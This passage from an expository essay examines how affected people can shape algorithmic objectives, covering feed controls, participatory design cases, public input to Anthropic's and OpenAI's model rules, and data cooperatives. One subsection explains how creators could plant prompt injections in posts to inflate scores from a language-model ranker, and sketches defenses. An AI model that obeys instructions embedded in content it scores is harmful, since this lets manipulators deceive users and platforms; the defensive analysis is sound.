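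The prediction about two-way controls is a real difference, but the paper presents it as an expectation, without data. The music experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since telling people about the algorithm led them to adapt to it instead of simply choosing what they liked. But participants couldn't tell the player in words what they wanted, so the experiment didn't test such controls.

A field experiment could help test this. A platform could give a working text box to half its users, chosen at random, and tell half of each group that watch time now counts for more. If Boutilier and colleagues are right, this news should change viewing habits less among people with the working box. The experiment would have to run for months, because people need time to learn whether they can rely on the box. Researchers could also ask participants to rate random posts, guarantee that the ratings won't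 affect their feeds, and compare the ratings with what participants type in the box. A large gap would suggest exaggeration, although some people may just describe their tastes badly.

A private viewing mode that doesn't affect later recommendations would provide another measure. The more people's private viewing differs from their ordinary viewing, the more they are probably adjusting to the algorithm. Haupt and colleagues asked 100 American TikTok users about such a mode, and around 30% said they would watch a wider range of content. But about a third of them had embarrassing or risky videos in mind, so some of the difference would reflect a desire for privacy. Nearly 60% of all the users surveyed said they already did something to shape their feeds.

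### Posts dressed up to match requests

Creators have more reason than viewers to plan ahead because they compete for an audience that brings them money or influence. Boutilier and colleagues expect strategic behavior mainly from creators. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to recommenders, notes that creators may "play the visibility game" for commercial benefit.

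Creators can game a ranking based on stated wishes by making a post look like something people have asked for, just as they try to provoke clicks and replies when engagement determines the ranking. In the earlier example of CTRL-Rec's scoring, a film with the list (0, 3, 2) scored −2. If a distributor rewrites the film's description so that its list becomes (1, 3, 0), the score rises to 2, even though the film is the same.

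To game the controls, creators need to know what people want, and they can learn this from public requests such as "Dear Algo" posts. Boutilier and colleagues would like recommenders to tell creators about unmet demand in a form that protects users' privacy. This could help an honest creator decide what to make, but a dishonest one would also learn which labels to use.

The algorithms affect creators too, and platforms may want to ask them what they want. Boutilier and colleagues consider a platform that asks each creator how large an audience they need to keep creating. Creators would have a reason to overstate the number, but only somewhat, because if they asked for too much, the platform might decide that it can't satisfy them and send them nobody.

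Including engagement in the ranking gives some protection against false labels. Suppose a mislabeled post scores 0.9 for fit but only 0.2 for predicted engagement, because people leave when they see what it is. An accurately labeled post scores 0.7 and 0.5. In Meta's formula, the mislabeled post gets 0.2 + 0.7α and the accurately labeled one gets 0.5 + 0.2α, so the mislabeled post ranks higher only if the control weight, α, is above 0.6. A higher control weight gives people more say over their feeds, but it also makes false labels more effective.

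A platform can ease this conflict by checking posts against evidence that creators don't control, much as Alibaba checks price limits. For less precise requests, it could analyze the video instead of its description, or ask some of the people who made a request whether the post fitted it. Their answers would also reveal errors that weren't caused by gaming.

Coordinated accounts can also use the controls against other people's posts. Boutilier and colleagues mention that users might rate items dishonestly or answer preference questions falsely to help or harm particular creators. Rarely used controls are especially easy to manipulate. Suppose 100,000 people see a post, 5% like it and 0.2% tap "not interested". Another 300 coordinated accounts could raise likes by only 6%, from 5,000 to 5,300, but could raise "not interested" taps by 150%, from 200 to 500. A platform that treats these taps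 as a sign of poor quality for everyone therefore has to check who is making them. Surveys of randomly chosen users are harder to manipulate this way, because the accounts can't choose to take part.

### When a language model reads the posts

Ranking posts with a language model creates a new way to game the system, because the model reads text written by people who want a high score. The model receives its instructions and the post as one sequence of text and doesn't always distinguish them, so a post can include words meant to work as instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. Creators can also learn by trial and error which descriptions the model scores highly. Keyword filters aren't vulnerable to prompt injection, but anyone can get past one by adding the right word.

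Scorers make mistakes even when no one is trying to fool them, but Meta's published error rates don't measure how easily creators can fool them on purpose. Meta tested Shape Your Feed on a sample of users, so creators had little to gain by adapting to it. If every user had it, creators would have much more to gain, and the share of false matches could rise.

Possible defenses limit what a post's text can do. One model could turn each post into a short, neutral description, and another could compare only that description with the request. But the first model still has to read the original post, which could fool it into writing a false description. A small model that only produces numbers, like the one in CTRL-Rec, can't follow a written command in the same way, but misleading wording can still change its scores. A platform could also test whether a post's score depends heavily on one odd sentence,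 though this would catch crude attempts more easily than a post that is false throughout.

### Many objectives or one target

Varied personal objectives could make gaming less profitable, because a post dressed up for one wish doesn't match the others. Suppose *V* viewers are spread evenly over *n* different objectives. A creator gains *b* for each viewer that a dressed-up post reaches, and each version costs *c* to prepare. One version reaches *V*/*n* viewers, so it pays only if

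$$n < \frac{bV}{c}$$

Variety in people's objectives protects them less as rewriting gets cheaper. If gaming gains one cent from each of a million viewers, and each objective needs its own version at $100, gaming stops being profitable at 100 different objectives. If a language model can write each version for $1, that limit rises to 10,000.

Some wishes are also much more common than others. Compass users mostly asked for familiar subjects, and a creator who targets a popular one can reach many people at once. Creators have less to gain from targeting unusual wishes, which protects the people who hold them.

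Even when users set their own objectives, people trying to game the ranking still have some shared targets. If one language model scores posts for everybody, a trick that raises a post's score for any request works on all users. Clickbait also still helps if predicted engagement stays in the ranking formula. Using different scoring models for different groups of users would make any single trick less effective, but the platform would have to maintain and check them all.

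When most viewers keep the default objective, creators still have one large target to game. If 3% of a million viewers set their own objectives, the other 970,000 still share the platform's. At one cent per viewer, a post that games the default is worth up to $9,700, far more than its $100 cost. The few who use the controls may see fewer of these posts, but creators have little reason to stop making them.

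Disclosing operators' objectives, as Kasy proposes, creates a similar problem because creators can read them too. X's published weights, for example, show creators how heavily the ranking counts a reply. Keeping the weights secret wouldn't stop creators from experimenting, and it would leave ordinary users knowing less than the creators who experiment most. A platform can publish what it rewards while keeping the details of its fraud detection private.

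Popular third-party feeds give content creators a shared target again, on a smaller scale. Only a few of Bluesky's custom feeds have a large following, so a creator could concentrate on those. Custom feeds there usually select posts by keyword, which makes them easy to get into. Readers can leave a feed that fills up with spam, and its owner can tighten the rules, but owners who don't fully understand their own filters might be slow to do so.

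## Can affected groups help to write the objective?

Readers who dislike a custom feed on Bluesky can leave it without making other readers worse off. Individual control doesn't work when people compete for something scarce. A kidney can go to only one patient, so if patients could set the weights for their own cases, all of them would put themselves first and the hospital would still have to choose. A welfare office with enough staff to investigate 100 of 1,000 applications would have the same problem, because every applicant would set their own fraud score to zero. So would a dispatch app, because its drivers compete for the same rides.

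Chatbot users can ask for shorter or blunter answers without affecting anybody else. But most will keep the default behavior if they treat chatbots as they treat feeds, and some requests affect people outside the conversation. For example, if someone asks a chatbot for a thousand personalized political messages, those messages affect the voters who receive them, even though the voters aren't the ones using the chatbot. In each of these cases, one rule has to serve many people, so they can shape it only as a group.

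### A food charity and its dispatchers

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. When a shop has surplus food, a dispatcher at the charity chooses an organization to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whichever organization was convenient. As a result, 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations.

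The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce this work and spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance fairness against distance. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organization saves volunteers' time but can leave poorer neighborhoods with less.

The researchers recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. All the staff who oversaw the matching took part, and the other participants answered an email from the charity. All but one person were white. The researchers paid $10 an hour for the individual sessions, and 15 of the 23 participants completed all of them.

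The people who eat the food had the most at stake but no direct part in writing the objective. The charity had no contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues argued that they generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked. Staff of the recipient organizations spoke for them instead, which may have been the only practical choice.

### A model of each participant

The researchers used earlier interviews to choose eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the neighborhood, and the number of weeks since an organization's last donation. Each participant answered 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons, choosing which of two imaginary organizations should get a donation. From each participant's answers, the researchers estimated a weight for each factor, much as in the kidney studies described earlier. These weights made up the participant's model.

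Those who continued also wrote a scoring rule by hand, assigning points to each factor. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their first model.

To check the models, the researchers asked participants to judge 50 new pairs. Across the 14 participants with full results, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of the answers and the handwritten rules 78%. Accuracy varied widely, and one volunteer's learned model was right only 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A researcher showed each person graphs of both models, without revealing which was which, and went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the person. When participants then chose a model to represent them,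 ten picked the learned model and five the handwritten rule.

Some participants chose between the methods for reasons other than accuracy. One manager at a recipient organization chose his handwritten rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case choices. A staff member wrote a rule that favored poorer neighborhoods, but her comparisons gave more weight to travel time, and she decided that the comparisons better reflected what mattered in practice. Either choice could count as a reflective preference, and the two methods would have sent the food to different places.

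Eight participants dropped out before this check, but the final algorithm still counted votes from their learned models. More than a third of the models in the vote therefore came from people who had never compared their model with an alternative.

### How 23 models vote on a delivery

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organizations. The algorithm combines the rankings with the Borda rule, under which an organization ranked *k*th out of *m* gets *m* − *k* points from that voter. Almost all participants thought some groups should count for more than others, so the researchers averaged the participants' suggested shares and divided each group's votes equally among its members:

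$$B(x) = \sum_g \frac{V_g}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\big(m-\text{rank}_i(x)\big)$$

Here $V_g$ is the group's share of 100 votes and $n_g$ is its number of models.

| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

One staff member's model therefore had about five times the influence of a recipient organization's. Participants chose this arrangement themselves, because the staff run the service and know every part of it. The group might have chosen differently if the people who eat the food had taken part.

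Suppose the staff rank three organizations A, B, C, the recipient organizations and donors rank them C, B, A, and the volunteers rank them B, C, A. A gets 92 points (46 × 2), C gets 89 and B gets 119, so B wins although only the volunteers put it first. In practice, the algorithm's top suggestions often included no group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those first choices as well. Other voting rules would treat such compromises differently.

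The algorithm shows a dispatcher the top twelve organizations, with their points and each group's average ranking, and the dispatcher picks which one gets the food. Almost all participants liked this, because a dispatcher may know something that isn't in the model, such as which organization makes peach pies.

### Fairer deliveries on paper

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations from five months of 2018 and compared its first choices with what dispatchers had done.

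| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organization | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100 when one organization gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. But choosing organizations at random gave an index of 32, so donations could be spread evenly without anyone's participation. Any method that didn't rely on a busy dispatcher's memory might have done it. More impressively, the algorithm sent more food to poorer areas and still shortened the trips.

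The comparison can't isolate the value of participation because it includes no algorithm that engineers or managers designed alone. It also counts every suggested delivery as completed. The simulation checked opening hours and food type, but a real dispatcher must also handle organizations that refuse a donation and trips that no volunteer wants.

Participants said that including several groups made the algorithm fairer and made them trust both it and the charity more. Eight came to view the charity more favorably, some because they had found the choices hard themselves. But these were volunteers who had spent hours with the researchers, and one donor said he trusted the algorithm because he had come to know the people building it. A driver or food pantry worker who took no part might feel differently.

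Openness about the models also lowered one volunteer's trust. She cared most about poverty and access to food, saw that the staff gave these less weight, and concluded that the charity held different principles from hers. She still considered the algorithm fair. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but learned from the same graphs that many did not. They also discovered that colleagues had been applying different criteria to the same decisions.

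### Strangers set priorities for kidney patients

The kidney-exchange study applied a similar method to a life-and-death decision, but its participants had no direct stake in it. A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two pairs can swap if each donor matches the other pair's patient. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie, for example when one pair could swap with either of two others but not both, and someone has to decide which patients don't get a kidney.

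Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked members of the public which characteristics should count when choosing who receives a kidney. They then asked online participants to compare eight types of patient, defined by two versions each of age, drinking habits and other health problems. They estimated a weight for each type and used the weights only to choose between equally large sets of swaps, so the weights never reduced the number of transplants.

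In simulations, changing the exact weights made little difference as long as the order of the types stayed the same. The order mattered a good deal, because patients of low-ranked types got fewer transplants than they would have without any priorities. The people who ranked the types had no stake in the result as kidney patients, and the patients had no chance to respond. A hospital can use a survey like this to learn what the public thinks, but the survey gives the affected people no control over the objective. Letting patients take part would raise a different problem, because each would have an interest in the result.

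A single set of weights also hides disagreement. A follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), describes an algorithm that instead draws a set of preferences at random from the range participants expressed, so the outcome sometimes reflects a minority view.

There appears to be no published record of the food algorithm or the kidney weights in everyday use. Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the food algorithm with a larger group, including the people who eat the food. Several of the kidney researchers later studied whether people's moral choices are stable, and found the inconsistent answers described earlier.

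### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam tried its Smart Check system on real people. The city developed it to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation, a task caseworkers had done before. According to The Digital Speaker's commentary *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the model used 15 characteristics the city considered non-sensitive. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate score for each characteristic, so a caseworker can see what raised the total.

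The city consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. According to a 2025 investigation by the investigative group Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, council members feared that the system would add to the suspicion that people on benefits already faced, and they questioned whether the city should use an algorithm for this purpose at all.

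The city's changes addressed a different problem. In tests, the model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants. The developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more, until the differences shrank. But when the city piloted the model on live applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The Pulitzer Center's summary of the investigation attributes the city's decision to scrap the system to these remaining biases. The pilot had also failed to show that the model was effective, according to the account carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

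The reversal shows that correcting a model on old data guarantees little. Reweighting balances the errors for the people in the training records, and new applicants may differ from them. Even a perfectly balanced model would not have resolved the council's objection, which was to the system's purpose. If a city looks for fraud among people who ask for help, equal error rates only mean that it suspects innocent people in each group equally often.

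Dutch law requires municipalities to let benefit recipients advise on welfare policy but leaves the decision with the municipality, so the council could not stop the project. Amsterdam went ahead with the pilot despite the council's objection and ended the project when the results were poor. A notice for Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council as having given "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, without indicating that the council had opposed it.

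### What workers can demand from an automated manager

Workers have stronger rights than welfare applicants in some countries, because labor law already gives their representatives a role. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies that organize work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It includes these rules on automated management:

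- Companies must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, including the main parameters and their relative importance.
- A human must review important decisions on request, and the company must give written reasons if it suspends an account.
- At least every two years, the company must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect people, with workers' representatives taking part.
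- Before introducing such a system or changing it substantially, the company must inform and consult the representatives, who can bring in an expert. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for the expert.

The first rule comes close to the disclosure of objectives that Kasy wants. Suppose a dispatch system ranks drivers by their distance from the passenger and by the share of offers they accept. Without disclosure, a driver sees only that good rides have become rare. If representatives learn that acceptance counts for most of the score, they can explain why drivers feel unable to refuse a long unpaid trip to a pickup. They can then propose giving acceptance a lower weight or leaving such refusals out of the calculation.

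The company still has to listen and discuss, but it doesn't need consent and can keep its weights afterward. Self-employed drivers also have weaker collective rights than employees, although the directive makes it easier for drivers to claim employee status. The deadline has only just passed, so nobody can yet say whether consultation changes what dispatch systems maximize.

German law goes further on workplace monitoring. An employer needs the agreement of the works council, which the employees elect, before introducing technology suited to monitoring their behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee makes a binding decision. This gives employees bargaining power over an automated manager that tracks them, but it doesn't cover every choice about what the business should maximize.

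### A thousand Americans write principles for Claude

The people a chatbot affects live all over the world and have no elected works council, so AI companies have turned to surveys. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

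Anthropic trained its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to criticize and compare its own answers. Members of the public helped write another version through Polis, an online tool where they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. The researchers kept statements that had support across opinion groups, merged similar ones and reworded them as training instructions. About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

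The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the publicly guided model showed less social bias in a standard test. The experiment was unusually complete because it used the public's wishes to train an actual model, though that model was for research. In 2024 Anthropic announced that it had included a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, in the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company chose which of the public's principles to adopt, and the project had already dropped contested statements because they lacked broad support.

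### OpenAI compares its rules with public opinion

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger international exercise that OpenAI ran on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The exercise had about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

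Participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings. A reasoning model, instructed to apply the Spec, ranked the same answers and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time on average. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time, so 80% is well above chance but still leaves real disagreement. The participants and the model disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

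The 80% agreement also depends on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already learned from data about human preferences, which could make it interpret the Spec in a way people liked. High agreement therefore doesn't show that people would approve of the Spec if they read it.

The researchers tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they increased agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against people's stated reasons. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as the importance people gave to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one researcher couldn't read responses from a million people. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether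 the final proposals reflected what they meant.

Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and practical limits. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one adopted change. The old text allowed "general" persuasive political content. The revision specified that this meant content for a broad or unspecified audience, and that the rule applied regardless of topic, politician or party. This clarified the rule but changed little of what it permitted.

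OpenAI did not adopt two wishes that were more consequential. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and many supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first because of the risk of mass political targeting, and postponed the second until it had better safeguards.

There is a good argument for the first refusal. Participants judged answers from the point of view of someone making a request, and the exercise didn't ask them to consider what would happen if millions of people made the same request. Tailored propaganda also affects the people it targets. An assembly that heard from both the people making such requests and the people targeted might have reached the same decision, but OpenAI made it alone.

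### OpenAI keeps the last word

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The new version drops much of the old guidance on style, so the model should adapt its style to each person's preferences.

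The order of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec has hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the Spec is still the only source of "root-level" instructions, which neither developers nor users can override. Users can override user-level principles by saying so. In October, a rule on controlling and communicating the side effects of the model's actions moved down to the user level, which gives users slightly more formal control.

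Public input has no fixed place in this order. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes collective alignment as a "public feedback mechanism" in which the company is investing. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI warned in advance that the higher a rule stood in the hierarchy, the less likely the company was to adopt a change to it. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that individual users can't change, where a collective say would matter most.

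### Approval without power

Long before AI, people suspected that consultation mainly makes decisions look legitimate. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of citizen participation on a ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed consultation as tokenism when officials gave no assurance that they would act on what they heard. Amsterdam's council and OpenAI's survey are both well below the top of her ladder, however sincerely the organizers listened.

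Sloane, Moss and colleagues make a similar criticism of machine learning in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organization uses people's involvement to make a system look ethical. They also point out that many people already participate through their work, by labeling data or correcting a system's errors, often without recognition or fair pay. Asking more people to contribute can therefore extract more work from them without giving them any control.

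Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, are more hopeful, but they too warn that companies can co-opt participation. They stress that "participation" covers very different activities. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, have used a tool called Turkopticon to rate employers, who also rate them. This gives workers some leverage over bad employers, which a place in a focus group would not. Abstaining can also be a way to take part, so people who don't respond to an invitation may be expressing a view.

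*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, found few cases near the top of Arnstein's ladder. It distinguishes projects that consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the result. Most of the projects it examined consulted or included people. Commercial pressure is part of the reason. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found that companies already involve stakeholders in software projects, mainly to serve customers and comply with rules, and that these aims rarely lead companies to share decisions.

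A practical test of participants' power is what happens when they say no. In Amsterdam, the pilot went ahead anyway. At OpenAI, a reviewer could set the proposal aside. In the food project, participants' models voted directly on every delivery, but a dispatcher could choose any of the top twelve organizations, and the charity could decline to use the algorithm. A German works council, by contrast, can hold up a monitoring system until the employer negotiates.

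Defenders of participation have proposed several ways to make it more than a formality. People should join before an organization decides to build a system, so that they can question its purpose. Sloane and colleagues want organizations to treat participation as work and pay for it, and to build long-term relationships suited to each place instead of seeking one method that works everywhere. Lee and colleagues recommend recruiting underrepresented groups directly, teaching people what they need to know and letting them update their models later. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without visible results can lead to "participation fatigue".

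The more power participants have, the more it matters who they are. An elected city council sets Amsterdam's welfare policy, and giving an advisory body a veto would let a small group overrule the representatives of all residents. But benefit recipients are a minority of voters, and the majority may care more about catching fraud than about how it feels to be a suspect. 23 mostly white volunteers can't speak for everybody who depends on donated food, and Lee and colleagues concede that participants might hold socially unacceptable views. They suggest that principles everyone could accept should limit what a group may decide. Someone would have to write those principles, and the affected people would have the same reasons to want a say in them.

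## Can people gain control by pooling their data?

Consultation gives people a say only while the organization that runs the system is willing to listen. People might have more bargaining power if they controlled something the organization needed, such as the records of behavior that a system needs to predict behavior. A large platform can easily do without one person's records, but it might make concessions to keep those of a large group. A data cooperative is an organization, owned and governed by its members, that manages their pooled data on their behalf.

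### How a data cooperative works

The details vary, but a cooperative of delivery drivers might work like this:

1. Drivers join, often for a small fee, and each gets one vote, however much data they contribute.
2. An app on the driver's phone records trips and pay, or the driver requests their records from the delivery company and uploads them.
3. The cooperative stores the records, ideally in accounts that only the driver can open to others.
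4. Members elect a board and vote on what the data may be used for.
5. The cooperative licenses data to a city or a university, under a contract that limits the purpose and the duration.
6. Income pays for the running costs, and members get the findings, any surplus, or both.

A vote can't force a member to share their data. The EU's Data Governance Act describes data protection rights as personal rights that people cannot waive. The board can negotiate terms for everybody, but it can't promise a company the whole membership's data because each member still has to consent.

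Pooled data could help members see what an algorithm does, bargain with the company that runs it, or build a rival. The first of these requires the least cooperation from people outside the group. Suppose an app pays $1.50 less per trip to drivers who refuse many offers, and pay varies from trip to trip with a standard deviation of $6. If a driver who refuses many offers and one who doesn't compare 20 trips each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of $1.90, so they can't tell the rule from bad luck. If a group pools 1,000 trips from each kind of driver, the standard error falls to 27 cents, which is small enough to make the $1.50 gap clear.

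### Drivers who compared their pay

Driver's Seat Cooperative, in the United States, used pooled data mainly to inform drivers about their work. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reports that its app for ride-hail and delivery drivers was free and that the cooperative sold aggregate data to municipalities. The Rockefeller Foundation reports that the cooperative tracked more than five million trips from 2019 on and showed drivers which apps and trips paid best. Mozilla Foundation's *gig workers find solidarity through data* describes how members used the data to choose which platforms to work for. Both foundations funded the cooperative, so they had a reason to present it favorably.

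None of these accounts mentions a company changing its dispatch system's objective. Drivers learned to work around the algorithms, which may have raised their pay, but the companies left the algorithms' weights unchanged. By March 2024, the Platform Co-op Directory described the cooperative's work in the past tense and listed funding and competition for market share as its difficulties, but did not record a closure. It also listed 10 members, who must be a much narrower group than the app's users, because ten drivers could not have made five million trips.

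### Members who license their health records

*Data cooperative*, an overview in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, suggests that the largest and most successful data cooperatives so far may be those for health data. On MIDATA, a Swiss platform, people can see which groups use their data and why, and can change access permissions at any time. Research groups and startups connect their apps to the platform, and account holders choose which studies may use their records. According to the University of Bologna's *Cooperative di dati nella prassi (casistica)*, account holders may also become members of the cooperative and so help control it. Because membership is optional, people can contribute data without having a vote.

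Salus Coop in Barcelona describes itself as a citizens' data cooperative that speeds up health research. Its standard license allows only health research by nonprofit institutions that share their results freely, and members can withdraw.

Members of both cooperatives influence which research takes place, which may matter more to a patient than any ranking formula. But neither cooperative is known to have changed the objective of an existing system, such as a hospital's triage software or an insurer's risk score. Little independent research has examined how either works day to day, so the evidence for their successes comes largely from the cooperatives themselves.

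The 16 experts interviewed for *From Theory to Action* (Nicole, 2025) considered data cooperatives promising but rare and often limited in scale. *What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives?* (Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong, 2025) compares six of them and identifies four factors in whether they last: money, local circumstances, what members get out of joining, and dependence on large corporate platforms. That dependence is awkward for a cooperative meant to put pressure on such a platform.

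### Building a rival

The Drivers Cooperative in New York went further and ran its own ride-hailing service. It was more a workers' cooperative than a data cooperative, but its history shows that a rival needs capital. Axios reported that by June 2021 it had raised only about $300,000, mostly as debt. Venture capital had paid for years of price cuts in the industry.

Owning the platform let the drivers choose a different objective, a guaranteed $30 an hour, but the cooperative couldn't track how long they spent on the road. Documented's *The Rise and Fall of NYC’s Driver-Owned Ride-Share* reports that drivers had to phone in their hours and that staff kept records in spreadsheets. One employee had warned that the data needed to support such a guarantee didn't exist. Tortorici's *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (2026), based on 16 interviews and six months of observation, traces how the attempt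 to grow eventually separated the cooperative's members from its platform.

### Sharing a model without sharing the data

A cooperative that wants its own algorithm might seem to need a central store of everybody's records, which is expensive to protect. Federated learning avoids this. Each member's device downloads a shared model, improves it using the records on that device, and sends back only the changed parameters, the numbers inside the model. A server averages them:

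$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k$$

Here *K* is the number of devices and $\theta_k$ are the parameters from device *k*. If three phones return 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the same parameter, the shared model gets 0.5, and the process starts again.

Parameters can still reveal information about the records used to train them. A common safeguard is to clip each update, so that no device can change the model much, and to add random noise. The amount of noise determines a privacy parameter, ε. At ε = 2, including or leaving out one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 7.4 (*e*²), apart from a small allowance for failure.

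Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, ran a film recommender of this kind at ε = 2 for 53 days with 22 people in six countries. Participants could switch between a ranking by personal taste and one that gave genre variety 60% of the weight, so they did choose the system's objective, although the researchers had written both options. They could also leave the shared training and use a purely local model. Participants changed settings 248 times in total, or about 11 times each.

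People clicked on 65.4% of the recommendations in the personalized mode and 62.1% in the varied one. The paper concludes that users prefer personalization, but with 1,867 recommendations in total, the gap could easily be chance, and clicks don't show which mode people would rather have. To measure the clicks, the researchers logged interactions on secure servers. Federated training keeps raw data out of the model's training, but the operator's app can still collect it for other reasons, so it matters who runs the server and writes the code, and a cooperative could do both.

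### What European law offers

The Data Governance Act defines data cooperatives as organizations that help members exercise their rights over their data, discuss which uses would serve them best, and negotiate terms before consenting. But companies don't have to negotiate with these cooperatives. The Act also requires organizations that offer such services to stay neutral and use the data only to provide them. A cooperative would therefore need a separate legal entity to train a rival algorithm on the same data.

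The Act is still in force as of early December 2026, but the EU is preparing to repeal it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would move a lighter version of the rules into another law, the Data Act. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), makes registration voluntary and drops the requirement for a separate legal entity, which would make it easier to build a rival. Its new definitions omit data cooperatives, though a cooperative could probably still qualify under the general definition of a data intermediation service.

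Member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), and the text can change until the two sides agree. A draft by two of Parliament's committees contains new rules on data intermediation (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). A split in the largest party group halted Parliament's talks at one point, according to the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv (*Digital Omnibus*).

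Voluntary registration may help these organizations less than it seems. MediaLaws' *The Data Omnibus*, a legal analysis, argues that compulsory registration was never their main obstacle, and that they lacked support from governments and the Commission.

Two other proposed changes could affect bargaining power more. The Commission wants to limit people's right to see their own data to "data protection purposes". Uber drivers have requested their data to defend their rights as workers, and a company might refuse such requests under the new wording. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. The governments' version also states that companies may train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest. Threatening to withhold consent would then achieve nothing, so members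 would have to object to the training instead.

### Withholding data

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways people can use their data to put pressure on a company. They can withhold it (a data strike), deliberately supply misleading data, or give it to a competitor.

A data strike works only if the company's predictions get noticeably worse without the strikers' data. Suppose prediction error falls with the amount of data *n* as $n^{-\beta}$. If β is 0.5 and 10% of users withdraw all their data, the error rises by 5.4%. If β is 0.1, because the company already has more data than it can use well, the same strike raises the error by 1.1%, and a strike by half of all users raises it by only 7%.

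The same diminishing returns help a competitor, which gains most from the first data it gets. In simulations by Vincent and Hecht (2021), a small competitor could in some cases get 80% of the way to the larger company's best performance if 20% of users gave it their data. This makes giving data to a competitor look more promising than withholding it. But the simulations cover only the quality of predictions, and a real competitor, The Drivers Cooperative, also needed passengers, money and a working app.

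### How a small group can change what a model learns

People can also keep supplying data but coordinate what it contains, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. Individual users already choose what to click to improve their own feeds. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) examines how large a group must be to teach a model something specific.

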